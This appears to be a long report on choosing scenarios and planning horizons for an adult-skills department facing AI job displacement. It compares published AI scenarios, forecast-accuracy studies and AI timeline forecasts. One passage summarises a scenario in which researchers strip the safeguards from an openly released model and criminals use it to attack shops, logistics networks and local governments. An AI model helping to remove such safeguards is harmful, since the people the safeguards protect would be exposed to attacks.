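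The Centre dropped job losses from its nine core parameters because it thought job losses depended largely on how autonomous AI systems become. That makes sense for readers interested in treaties, but it removes the outcome the department most needs to vary.

### Five scenarios on six scales

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published an update to its scenarios. In response to peer reviewers' comments, the team separated labour displacement from adoption, so that it didn't confuse how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. It also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 instead of using two extremes, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations for six uncertainties. The team rewrote all the scenarios but kept many of the earlier themes, and it added a scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

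| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good. For example, a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

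The most useful comparison for the department is between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of the tasks a remote worker could do. In Augmented Growth, law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. If both are plausible, job losses don't depend only on capability, and a retraining plan that works in one scenario might fail in the other.

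One way to check the variety of a set is to add up the differences between each pair of scenarios across all six scales. The largest possible total for a pair is 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off differ by 17 points, while Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ by only 8. The average across all pairs is 11.6, and two combinations picked at random would differ by 9.6 on average, so the set is somewhat more varied than a random one. The measure is crude, though, because it counts one point of cooperation the same as one point of labour displacement.

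The totals also don't show which combinations are missing. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, because the Office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. None of the five scenarios has very capable AI that employers mostly leave unused, although the Office accepts that this could happen. The only scenario with the highest capability score also has the lowest security score, so a reader could easily conclude that one causes the other.

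Some gaps are unavoidable, because two five-point scales have 25 combinations and five scenarios can cover at most five of them. The department should check whether any of the missing combinations could change its decision.

### Scenarios graded by capability

Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD varied only how fast AI improves in their main scenarios, rather than combining several uncertainties. They reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extrapolated trends in what AI systems can do. They then scored each scenario on nine OECD indicators that compare AI with human abilities, where level 5 is roughly human performance.

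| Ability | Late 2024, and if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
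| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each scenario also came with a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed after its early successes, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate.

The scenarios also include predictions based on the task time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It records the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated it to mid-2030 for software tasks that AI completes more than half the time:

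- If progress stalls, the length doubles once and stops at 4 hours.
- If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than at the recent rate, and the length reaches 2 days.
- If progress continues at the recent rate, it reaches 24 days.
- If progress accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before, and it exceeds a month.

The estimate for the stalled scenario went out of date almost immediately. According to the Government Office for Science, AI systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Other abilities, such as handling objects, could still plateau, and the measure covers tidier tasks than most office work. But graded scenarios have the advantage that their numbers can turn out to be wrong, whereas it would be much harder to say when the Co-Pilot Economy had failed.

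A single axis avoids the question of whether two axes are independent, but a similar problem arises among the nine abilities. The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, so Hobbs and colleagues added eight variants in which some abilities improve much faster or slower than the others. In Forgetful AI, systems keep progressing but remain poor at learning and remembering. Their scores for social interaction and problem solving fall too, because both depend partly on memory. In Digital-Only AI, systems improve at cognitive work but hardly at all at physical tasks, which would put payroll clerks at much greater risk than plumbers.

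Scenarios with the same score can also differ. Social interaction scores 3 whether progress slows or continues, but in the slower scenario AI can manage only simple exchanges with several people, while in the faster one it can maintain working relationships with them.

The main limitation of these scenarios for the department is that they describe what AI systems can do but cover little about how employers use them. The department could use the OECD trajectories to define "slow" and "fast" AI progress, but it would still have to add assumptions about employers and money.

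### Nine parameters on two axes

A team that builds its scenarios from many parameters may still present them on a grid. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and whether one developer dominates.

These axes make the set easier to navigate but leave out much of what separates the scenarios. A two-way grid has only four cells, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. The endings can be even harder to tell apart on the grid. In the Plateau scenario, a leading company bets on a huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave, but cheap AI tools continue to spread and most people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. A group of researchers removes the safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics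 networks and local governments.

Several developers remain in business in both endings, so the second axis does little to distinguish the endings. A town council would care much more about whether the guardrails held, which was one of the original nine parameters but isn't on either axis. Someone who saw only the diagram might think that the number of developers mattered most.

The diagram omits some parameters, which is acceptable as long as readers go on to the stories. Anyone testing a policy should use the list of parameters, because the policy may depend on one of those omitted.

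### Mapping routes to the future

The Plateau scenario branches at the training run of 2027, and both endings share the same story until then. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed a more general version of this idea in their 2019 paper on paths to human-level AI. They thought earlier maps of those paths were often little more than lists of milestones. They suggested scenario mapping methods, in which experts draw a network of possible developments, with arrows showing which ones could lead to others.

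A grid or a table of combinations describes where the world might end up, while a map also includes the order of events. For example, the department could draw two routes to a future in which employers hand over most payroll work to AI. On one route, AI improves until it makes very few mistakes. On the other, AI hardly improves, but software companies build today's systems into every payroll package. The end result is similar, but the department would see different warning signs and have different amounts of time to prepare.

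A map with ten two-way forks could produce 1,024 routes, so a team still has to choose among them. Making the map also requires experts who know which developments depend on which others, and they may disagree about those dependencies. The map is probably most useful for showing where scenarios separate, which helps a team find signposts.

### Four scenarios for the department

The department has only eight combinations, so it can look at all of them. None is clearly inconsistent, because employers could give AI much or little work whether it improves quickly or slowly.

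The department can choose four of the eight scenarios so that every pair of uncertainties appears in all four possible combinations. AI progress and the handover of work mostly rise together in the British set, but they would not always do so in these four.

| Scenario | AI progress | Work handed over | Money for adult skills | What the department would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Years | Slow | Little | Tight | Fairly stable office jobs, an older workforce and fewer courses |
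| Catching Up | Slow | Much | Adequate | Many displaced clerks, and enough money to retrain them |
| Held Back | Fast | Little | Adequate | Few job losses so far, but many if the barriers fall |
| Overtaken | Fast | Much | Tight | Courses that go out of date as more people need them |

All four scenarios assume that the workforce ages and that employers use AI at least as widely as they do today. So in the scenarios where "little" work is handed over to AI, the amount is little more than it is today.

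Only one other set of four has the same balance. It includes a future with slow progress, little handover and adequate money, in which the present system would probably cope. But it leaves out the future with fast progress, a large handover and tight budgets, which would strain the department most, so the department has good reason to prefer the set that includes Overtaken. That is still a judgement, but ministers can see which futures were chosen and which were left out.

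The scenarios don't yet have a date, but their labels depend on one. A large handover of work by 2028 would come when people were halfway through their courses, while the same change by 2040 would leave time to rebuild the whole system.

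## How a planning horizon is chosen

The department's four scenarios still lack a planning horizon, the future date or event up to which planners look ahead. People easily confuse it with three other things.

A budget cycle is the period for which a finance ministry promises funding. If the department gets its funding three years at a time, it knows its income until 2029, but a rebuilt retraining system would last much longer.

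A forecast resolves when someone can check it. The panel's forecast about employers handing their payroll to AI by 2031 resolves that year, whatever horizon the scenarios use.

METR's task time horizon is a length of work, not a date. A doubling means only that AI systems can complete longer tasks, though a minister who hears that "the horizon has doubled" might reasonably think that the department should plan twice as far ahead.

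### The horizons futurists use

*Time and Possibility*, a post on a University of Turku blog, draws on two papers about the horizons that futurists choose. Nordlund (2012) put the normal range at 5 to 50 years. Brier (2005) collected reasons for staying within a range like this. Futurists avoid shorter periods because too little can change in them, and because they want to set their work apart from media commentary on the near future. They avoid longer periods for five reasons:

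- clients don't need them;
- people can't relate to a future that far away;
- forecasting becomes harder;
- the results sound like science fiction;
- accounts of the future change the future, and do so more as the period gets longer.

Several of these reasons are about customers and professional reputation. The last is that a forecast can affect what it predicts. If the department published a forecast that bookkeeping jobs would vanish, adults might stop training as bookkeepers, and employers who then couldn't find any might buy software sooner.

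In policy advice the usual range is narrower. Bauer (2018), in *When is the future?*, found that horizons in environmental assessment, technology assessment and foresight often span 10 to 20 years, with an upper limit of 50. RIVM says there is no clear-cut method for choosing a horizon. It suggests that 25 years might suit public health, where ageing is very important, and that climate studies may look more than 50 years ahead. For technology, even ten years may be challenging.

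This advice would give the adult-skills department two different horizons, 25 years for ageing and ten or fewer for technology, because its question involves both. The department would do better to start with the decision it has to make.

### How long the decision lasts

Suppose the department needs two years to design the new system and another three before the first students graduate. It then expects to use the system for ten years. To see whether the rebuild is worthwhile, it has to look ahead:

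2 + 3 + 10 = 15 years

If the rebuild begins in 2026, the horizon is 2041. A five-year horizon would end in 2031, when the first students graduate, so it would include all the disruption and almost none of the benefit.

The department can shorten this by promising a review after three years of use:

2 + 3 + 3 = 8 years

Ministers would then need to decide only whether the rebuild makes sense up to 2034, when they could keep, change or close the system.

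The shorter horizon depends on ministers having a real choice in 2034. If most of the money has gone into new buildings, closing the system won't recover it. Leased classrooms and short contracts would make it easier for ministers to act on the review, though they may cost more each year. If ministers decided in 2034 to replace the system, and the replacement took as long as the first rebuild, its first students would graduate in 2039. Colleges would have to keep teaching the unsuitable courses for up to five more years, unless they could fix them sooner.

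Eight years is enough to plan up to the next decision, but the consequences of a bad rebuild could last longer. The department can use a 2034 horizon to decide how much to commit now and a 2041 horizon to check what might go wrong later.

Armed forces face the same issue with longer lead times. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, note that a major American weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operational use. The underlying research can take another ten years or more. An army that refused to look beyond ten years because forecasts were unreliable would still be choosing weapons for 2046, but without stating what it expected 2046 to be like.

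### Why the criteria conflict

The life of the decision is one criterion. The horizon must also be long enough for the uncertainties to matter. RIVM warns that if it is too close, the scenarios will all look like the present.

A formula that actuaries use shows how quickly a risk builds up. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

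1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) show in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes a 63.4% chance over a century. They also mention a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that large employers suddenly stop hiring junior office staff. The chance of this happening is 19% within four years, 34% within eight and 54% within fifteen. The department could treat it as an unlikely shock in a four-year plan, but a fifteen-year plan that ignored it would be hard to defend.

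Political cycles favor shorter horizons. According to RIVM, policymakers in practice seldom look more than one or two years ahead. GO-Science tells teams to look past the next policy cycle and the next election, to 10 or 20 years or more. But a minister who starts the rebuild in 2026 would have to fund five years of work before anyone graduated, and a successor would probably get the credit. RIVM suggests reassuring policymakers that findings about the far future will eventually become actions for the coming years. That may keep ministers involved, but it doesn't change what they gain or lose by starting the rebuild.

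A longer horizon can also help people think differently. In *When You Think About the Future, What's Your Time Horizon?*, Swanson (2019) describes a webinar held by KnowledgeWorks, an American education organisation that normally looks ten years ahead. A participant asked why it didn't use a shorter horizon, since change was speeding up and technology would be quite different within three to five years. Swanson answered that people find it easier to question their assumptions about a more distant date, and that education systems often change slowly even when the world around them changes quickly.

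The second answer is stronger, and it applies to the department. New software could change an office within months, but the department would still need five years to produce its first graduates.

The first answer is plausible, but Swanson bases it on experience as a practitioner and cites no test of it. A college principal may discuss the closure of her own campus more calmly if it would happen in 2041, after she has retired, but she may also take the discussion less seriously for that reason. In *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) surveyed 572 people online and concluded that individuals think about the future less than futurists might hope. Respondents who thought about it more tended to imagine it more clearly and feel more optimistic about it. A workshop of volunteers may therefore be more comfortable with 2041 than the ministers who have to act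 on its results.

A department can't satisfy all these criteria with one date. The life of the decision should probably count most, because the department will live with the consequences for that long whether or not it has planned for them. The other criteria are more useful for deciding how to work within that horizon, for example by describing 2034 in detail and 2041 more roughly.

### How accuracy falls with distance

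People write scenarios for things they can't predict, so a planning horizon may extend beyond the limit of prediction. But every scenario also takes some things as given. If these stop being reliable in 2035, scenarios for 2041 all rest on the same unstated guess. It therefore helps to know how well people have predicted things ten or more years ahead.

The most discouraging figures come from Fye and colleagues (2013), whose study Kott and Perconti summarise. Each forecast gave a year in which some technological event would happen. Fye and colleagues counted it as a success if it was off by no more than 30% of the time between the year it was made and the year it predicted. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013, and one made in 2000 for 2020 succeeded if the event happened between 2014 and 2026.

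About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did, even though the more distant forecasts had wider windows for success. This is fairly good evidence against a plan that depends on a technology arriving at a particular time more than ten years away. The study removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so its results don't cover very long horizons.

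Kott and Perconti got a much more favorable result for forecasts of military technology. They took 81 statements about 2020 from five sets of publications dating from 1991 to 2000, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges. The average score was 0.76.

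The 14% and 76% figures differ partly because the two teams defined success differently. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen near the predicted year. Kott and Perconti only required the technology to exist by 2020 in some developed country, as a tested system, a product for sale or an experimental deployment. A system that arrived in 2003 counted in full. Predicting that armies will have armed drones by 2020 is much easier than predicting the year they will get them.

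There are other reasons to be careful with the 0.76:

- The paper came out in 2018, so the judges were scoring forecasts for a year that hadn't arrived.
- The team removed caveats. "Possible by 2020 if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020".
- Some statements nearly contradicted each other. One writer expected combat aircraft with high-power lasers, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, so the set was likely to contain some hits whatever happened.
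- The score ignores technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others.

The last point matters most to a planner, because a list could score 100% and still leave out an invention that makes a weapon useless.

The differences between technologies are more informative than the average. The 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensing and communications, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical systems, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) had found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that steady improvements in computing were already visible in 1967, which made their continuation easier to predict. A horizon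 of 20 or 30 years may therefore be reasonable for forecasting the general direction of a well-established technology, but these studies provide no evidence that forecasts of its timing are reliable.

### Twenty-five years of political forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues tested political forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. By 2022 the researchers could check the forecasts at all three horizons.

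The forecasting questions were deliberately about nuclear status and borders, which change slowly. In the 25-year questions, the listed countries became declared nuclear powers 12% of the time, and borders changed 23% of the time. A forecaster could therefore do fairly well by always predicting no change, so the useful test is whether forecasters could pick out the countries that would change.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a 2024 follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues measured this with a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. A score of 0.9 means that if we pick at random one case that happened and one that didn't, there is a 90% chance that the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened.

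| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were almost as good at forecasting 25 years ahead as five. Specialists in borders had no clear advantage over other people, and both groups got noticeably worse as the horizon lengthened. By a different measure, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, error on borders grew 2.5 times as fast as error on nuclear weapons.

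Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's view that events are more predictable when their causes are more regular. A specialist can check whether a country has the materials, skills and motives needed to build a nuclear weapon, but borders change for reasons that vary from one dispute to the next. Treisman even found that the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict in the distant future than in the near future.

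The nuclear result depends on very few events and very few specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and only four of the 1988 participants and eleven of the 1997 participants counted as specialists. On average, the specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years. If Iran had become one and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and rushed answers, and see the study mainly as a starting point for further work.

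Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a rule that nobody can see beyond five or ten years. They suggest setting a different limit for each driver. Ageing resembles the nuclear questions because its causes are few and measurable. Employers' use of AI may be more like the border questions, because each employer has its own managers, contracts and customers. The department could reasonably rely on a claim about ageing up to 2041 and be more cautious about a claim about employers.

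### Why so few forecasts can be checked

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He found it difficult to learn much from earlier studies or from a follow-up study that the funder had commissioned specifically on long-range forecasts.

Old forecasts often use imprecise wording, and even those with numbers can be hard to score. One example on the website of the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. An error of only 4% seems good for a twenty-year forecast, but it amounts to roughly 250 million people. Because the forecaster gave no margin of error, a reader can call the forecast a success or a failure.

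Other forecasts are precise but can't be checked because the information is secret, unreliable or missing. Open Philanthropy says this is especially common over long periods, since a government may stop measuring something it measured when the forecast was made. For example, if the department predicts the number of "clerical workers" in 2041 and the statistics office redefines clerical work in 2033, nobody will be able to score the prediction properly.

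Muehlhauser's review therefore doesn't support any particular limit on how far ahead forecasts work. It is a reason to distrust any confident claim that they work for ten years and then fail, or that they work for thirty.

### Horizons set by an event

Forecasters seem better at predicting that something will happen than at predicting when. One response is to end the exercise at an event rather than a date. The department could ask what it should have ready by the time employers advertise half as many junior office jobs as they did in 2026, instead of asking what retraining will look like in 2041.

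*Time and Possibility* argues more generally that futurists should ask what is possible, and how far ahead they can trace it, before choosing a timescale. For example, someone might think it plausible that physicists will build a new particle collider, estimate that this would take some decades, and have nothing plausible to say about what comes afterwards. If they had started with a 50-year horizon, they might have had no plausible scenario to write.

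GO-Science illustrates the future with a cone that widens with distance, because more outcomes become possible as time passes. *Time and Possibility* says that the plausible part should shrink instead, because it becomes harder to base a scenario on credible assumptions. Both claims can be true if the cone represents what could happen and the shrinking part represents what people can describe with good reason. A team that looks too far ahead then has more possible futures to consider but can say less about each one.

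An event used as a horizon needs a precise definition. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which a forecasting question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "When AI transforms office work" fails this test. A fall of a stated size in office job adverts would pass if the planners also named the source of the adverts and listed the job titles that count.

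The horizon also needs a latest date, because the event may never happen. The department might write "when adverts for junior office jobs fall by half, or in 2041, whichever comes first". It would then have to consider the event happening early as well as late. If adverts fell by half in 2029, the new courses would have no graduates yet and the workforce would be only three years older. If they fell by half in 2040, the system would be near the end of its planned life. Shell did something similar for the oil shock in its phantom scenarios.

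Event-based horizons suit questions about readiness, where the order of events matters more than the year. They are less useful for budgets, since a finance ministry can't set aside money for an unspecified length of time. Most teams will need at least some dates.

### Two frameworks called three horizons

"Three horizons" is the name of two separate frameworks. Neither produces a planning horizon by itself, although the name suggests a choice between a near, a middle and a distant date.

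Bill Sharpe, Andrew Curry and Anthony Hodgson developed the version of the Three Horizons framework that futurists use. Hodgson and Sharpe (2007), in *Deepening Futures with System Structure*, describe it as based on "structural insight rather than calendar time". Its three horizons are overlapping patterns of change, and a team can find all of them in the present.

The first horizon is the established way of doing things, which fits its surroundings less well as they change. The third consists of ideas and practices at the margins that are based on different values and could eventually replace the first. The second is the unsettled area between them, where people try out innovations. In *Reperceiving the Future*, Hodgson (2020) also treats the horizons as different ways of seeing the future from the present moment.

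For the department, the first horizon is a system in which colleges teach fixed courses to people who have lost their jobs. A third-horizon idea might be for adults to retrain throughout their careers, before they lose a job. Second-horizon experiments might include short courses for people who are still employed.

An innovation can support either system. Hodgson and Sharpe use London's congestion charge as an example. The city charged people to drive into the centre, but exempted electric vehicles because of longer-term concerns about carbon emissions. A commuter could respond to the exemption by switching from the train to an electric car, and the new technology would then help preserve a transport system based on private cars. Similarly, a chatbot that teaches the department's old bookkeeping course may just make the old system cheaper to run.

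McKinsey's framework became well known through *The Alchemy of Growth* (1999), a book by the consultants Mehrdad Baghai, Stephen Coley and David White. The framework helps a company divide its attention between businesses at different stages of development, so that new ones are ready to grow when old ones slow down.

| | Sharpe, Curry and Hodgson | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a society or sector does something | The businesses of one company |
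| First horizon | The established system, which is losing its fit | Core businesses that earn most of today's profit |
| Second horizon | Experiments that may prolong the old system or help a new one | New businesses that are growing and need investment |
| Third horizon | Marginal practices and values that may become the next system | Small options on the future, such as research projects and pilots |
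| Purpose | To understand a transition | To keep the company growing |

McKinsey's framework and Sharpe, Curry and Hodgson's can place the same project in different horizons. A training company's bookkeeping chatbot might belong in McKinsey's third horizon because it is a small pilot with uncertain returns, but in Sharpe, Curry and Hodgson's framework it might only extend the first. The company could have many third-horizon projects in McKinsey's sense and still be unprepared for a world in which nobody wants its type of course.

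Andy Hines, an American futurist, uses the futurists' version to help choose dates. He suggests working out when each horizon is likely to dominate the topic and then aiming for the second. In a fast-moving field, the second horizon might be only three to five years away, while a slow one might still be in its first horizon by then. Most of his second-horizon projects look five to ten years ahead. Clients usually want five, but he tries to persuade them to accept at least ten.

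This check is helpful, but it would give the department two answers. Office work could be changing within five years, while colleges might still teach much the same courses. The department shouldn't average the two answers, because the gap between them is part of the problem it has to solve.

### The department's dates

The department can reasonably set its horizon at 2041 and describe each scenario in 2034 and 2041. In the Held Back scenario, where employers make little use of fast-improving AI, ministers should ask whether the rebuild would look wasteful at the 2034 review, and whether closing it then would leave the country with too few courses if employers changed their minds a few years later.

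They also have to check that the givens last that long. The ageing claim runs from 2026 to 2040, so it would have to be extended by only one year to reach 2041. The claim that employers will use AI at least as widely as they do now ends in 2036. That covers the review, but the department would have to defend the claim for another five years before holding it constant in every scenario up to 2041.

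## Choosing a horizon when the pace of AI is disputed

The department's claim about employers' use of AI only covers the period up to 2036, five years before its scenarios end. To extend it, staff need a view of AI in the late 2030s. But some forecasters expect AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, while others expect human-level AI around 2050.

### Why so many exercises stop at 2030

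The Government Office for Science, the OECD team, the World Economic Forum and Snyder (2026) all chose 2030. Snyder wrote *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* for business leaders at the Wharton School in November 2026, just over three years before 2030.

A few exercises look further. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035 (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, looks to 2036, and the UK Ministry of Defence to 2055. These bodies study alliances, institutions and armed forces, which mostly change more slowly than software.

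Planning for a later date still leaves the dispute about AI unresolved. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 46% of respondents expected a few actors to control the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop it. Few chose anything in between. The Council suggests that the first group expects progress to keep requiring huge amounts of computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap.

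The Government Office for Science says AI is progressing so quickly that a description of particular models would soon be out of date, so it describes outcomes in 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people will still do better than AI. This is a good reason to describe outcomes instead of models, but not to choose 2030 over 2032 or 2035.

Each of its scenarios also has a short outlook to 2040, which is looser because outcomes become much more uncertain. In Slow Burn, for example, organisations might gradually learn to use AI well in the 2030s, or a sudden breakthrough might surprise institutions that had got used to slow progress.

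The Office kept 2030 as its end date in both the 2023 and 2026 editions, so its horizon shrank from seven years to four. Keeping the date makes the editions easier to compare, but it gives the scenarios less time to unfold. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work from 2029 and has displaced large numbers of office workers by 2030, so employers, courts and unions have about a year to respond. With a seven-year horizon, the same scenario would have run to 2033 and could have included a political reaction.

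The department can't simply borrow these scenarios, because 2030 is a year before its first graduates would finish their courses.

### How a small disagreement grows

Many forecasts of AI progress start from METR's task time horizon, so people who disagree about how quickly it doubles can end up very far apart. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *T* months it has grown by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*d*)

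The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a fast rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 4 months and Eli Lifland 4.5 months, both down from 5.5. METR (2026) reports that its original data showed a doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. Its revised series since 2019 gives about 196.5 days, or roughly 6.5 months.

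| Years ahead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196.5 days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 4,100-fold | About 170-fold | 24 times |
| 10 | About 1.1 billion-fold | About 390,000-fold | About 2,700 times |

Nobody knows whether either rate will last four years, let alone ten, so these figures are extrapolations rather than forecasts. If the slower rate held, task length would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to about one working year by early 2030. At the faster rate, it would reach about 25 working years. It isn't clear what a 25-year software task would be, or how to measure the time a person would take to do it.

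Even Kokotajlo and Lifland's half-month difference grows to a factor of 2.5 over four years and 10 over ten.

The disagreement looks much smaller when measured in years. The twelve doublings that take four years at the faster rate take about six and a half at the slower one, and thirty doublings take about sixteen years instead of ten. Two planners whose forecasts of AI capability in 2036 differ by a factor of 2,700 may therefore differ by only about six years on when AI will reach a given level. This favours planning around an event rather than a fixed date, provided both planners think the event will happen.

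### What METR's figures can support

METR's measure has wide margins of error. For the model Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend changes somewhat with the mix of tasks.

An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's level amounts to only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it compounds over the planning horizon.

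A more serious problem is that AI may improve at different rates on different kinds of work. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. AI systems kept improving quickly on tasks where software could check the answer. But METR's staff found none of the systems' designs for new AI tests useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

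The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

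A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the tests, it would be only 20 months behind at the faster rate. Naam's more important claim is that performance on real work improves more slowly. He finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make progress look slower. METR's times are also for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times as quickly. Still, payroll work is probably more like Naam's messy tasks than a coding test. The department shouldn't use a task length from METR's chart directly in a scenario about clerks.

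### The dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), put measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project later revised that figure to 75%.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives August 2026 forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They differed far more on the date by which they gave a 90% chance of an automated coder, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. They worked together and used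 the same model, so unequal access to evidence can't explain much of the difference.

The group brought its dates forward again in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it. Each member also gave AI a chance of between 35% and 65% of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

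The evidence for this change is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says its researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to interpret much of it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are a few years away, not a few months.

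Lifland and colleagues' own record also gives reasons for caution. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report below 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also suggests the model wasn't reliable. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

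Other forecasters gave much later dates, though all of them answered before METR's November report. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If AGI did arrive by then, their median date was 2050. In July, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave much earlier dates.

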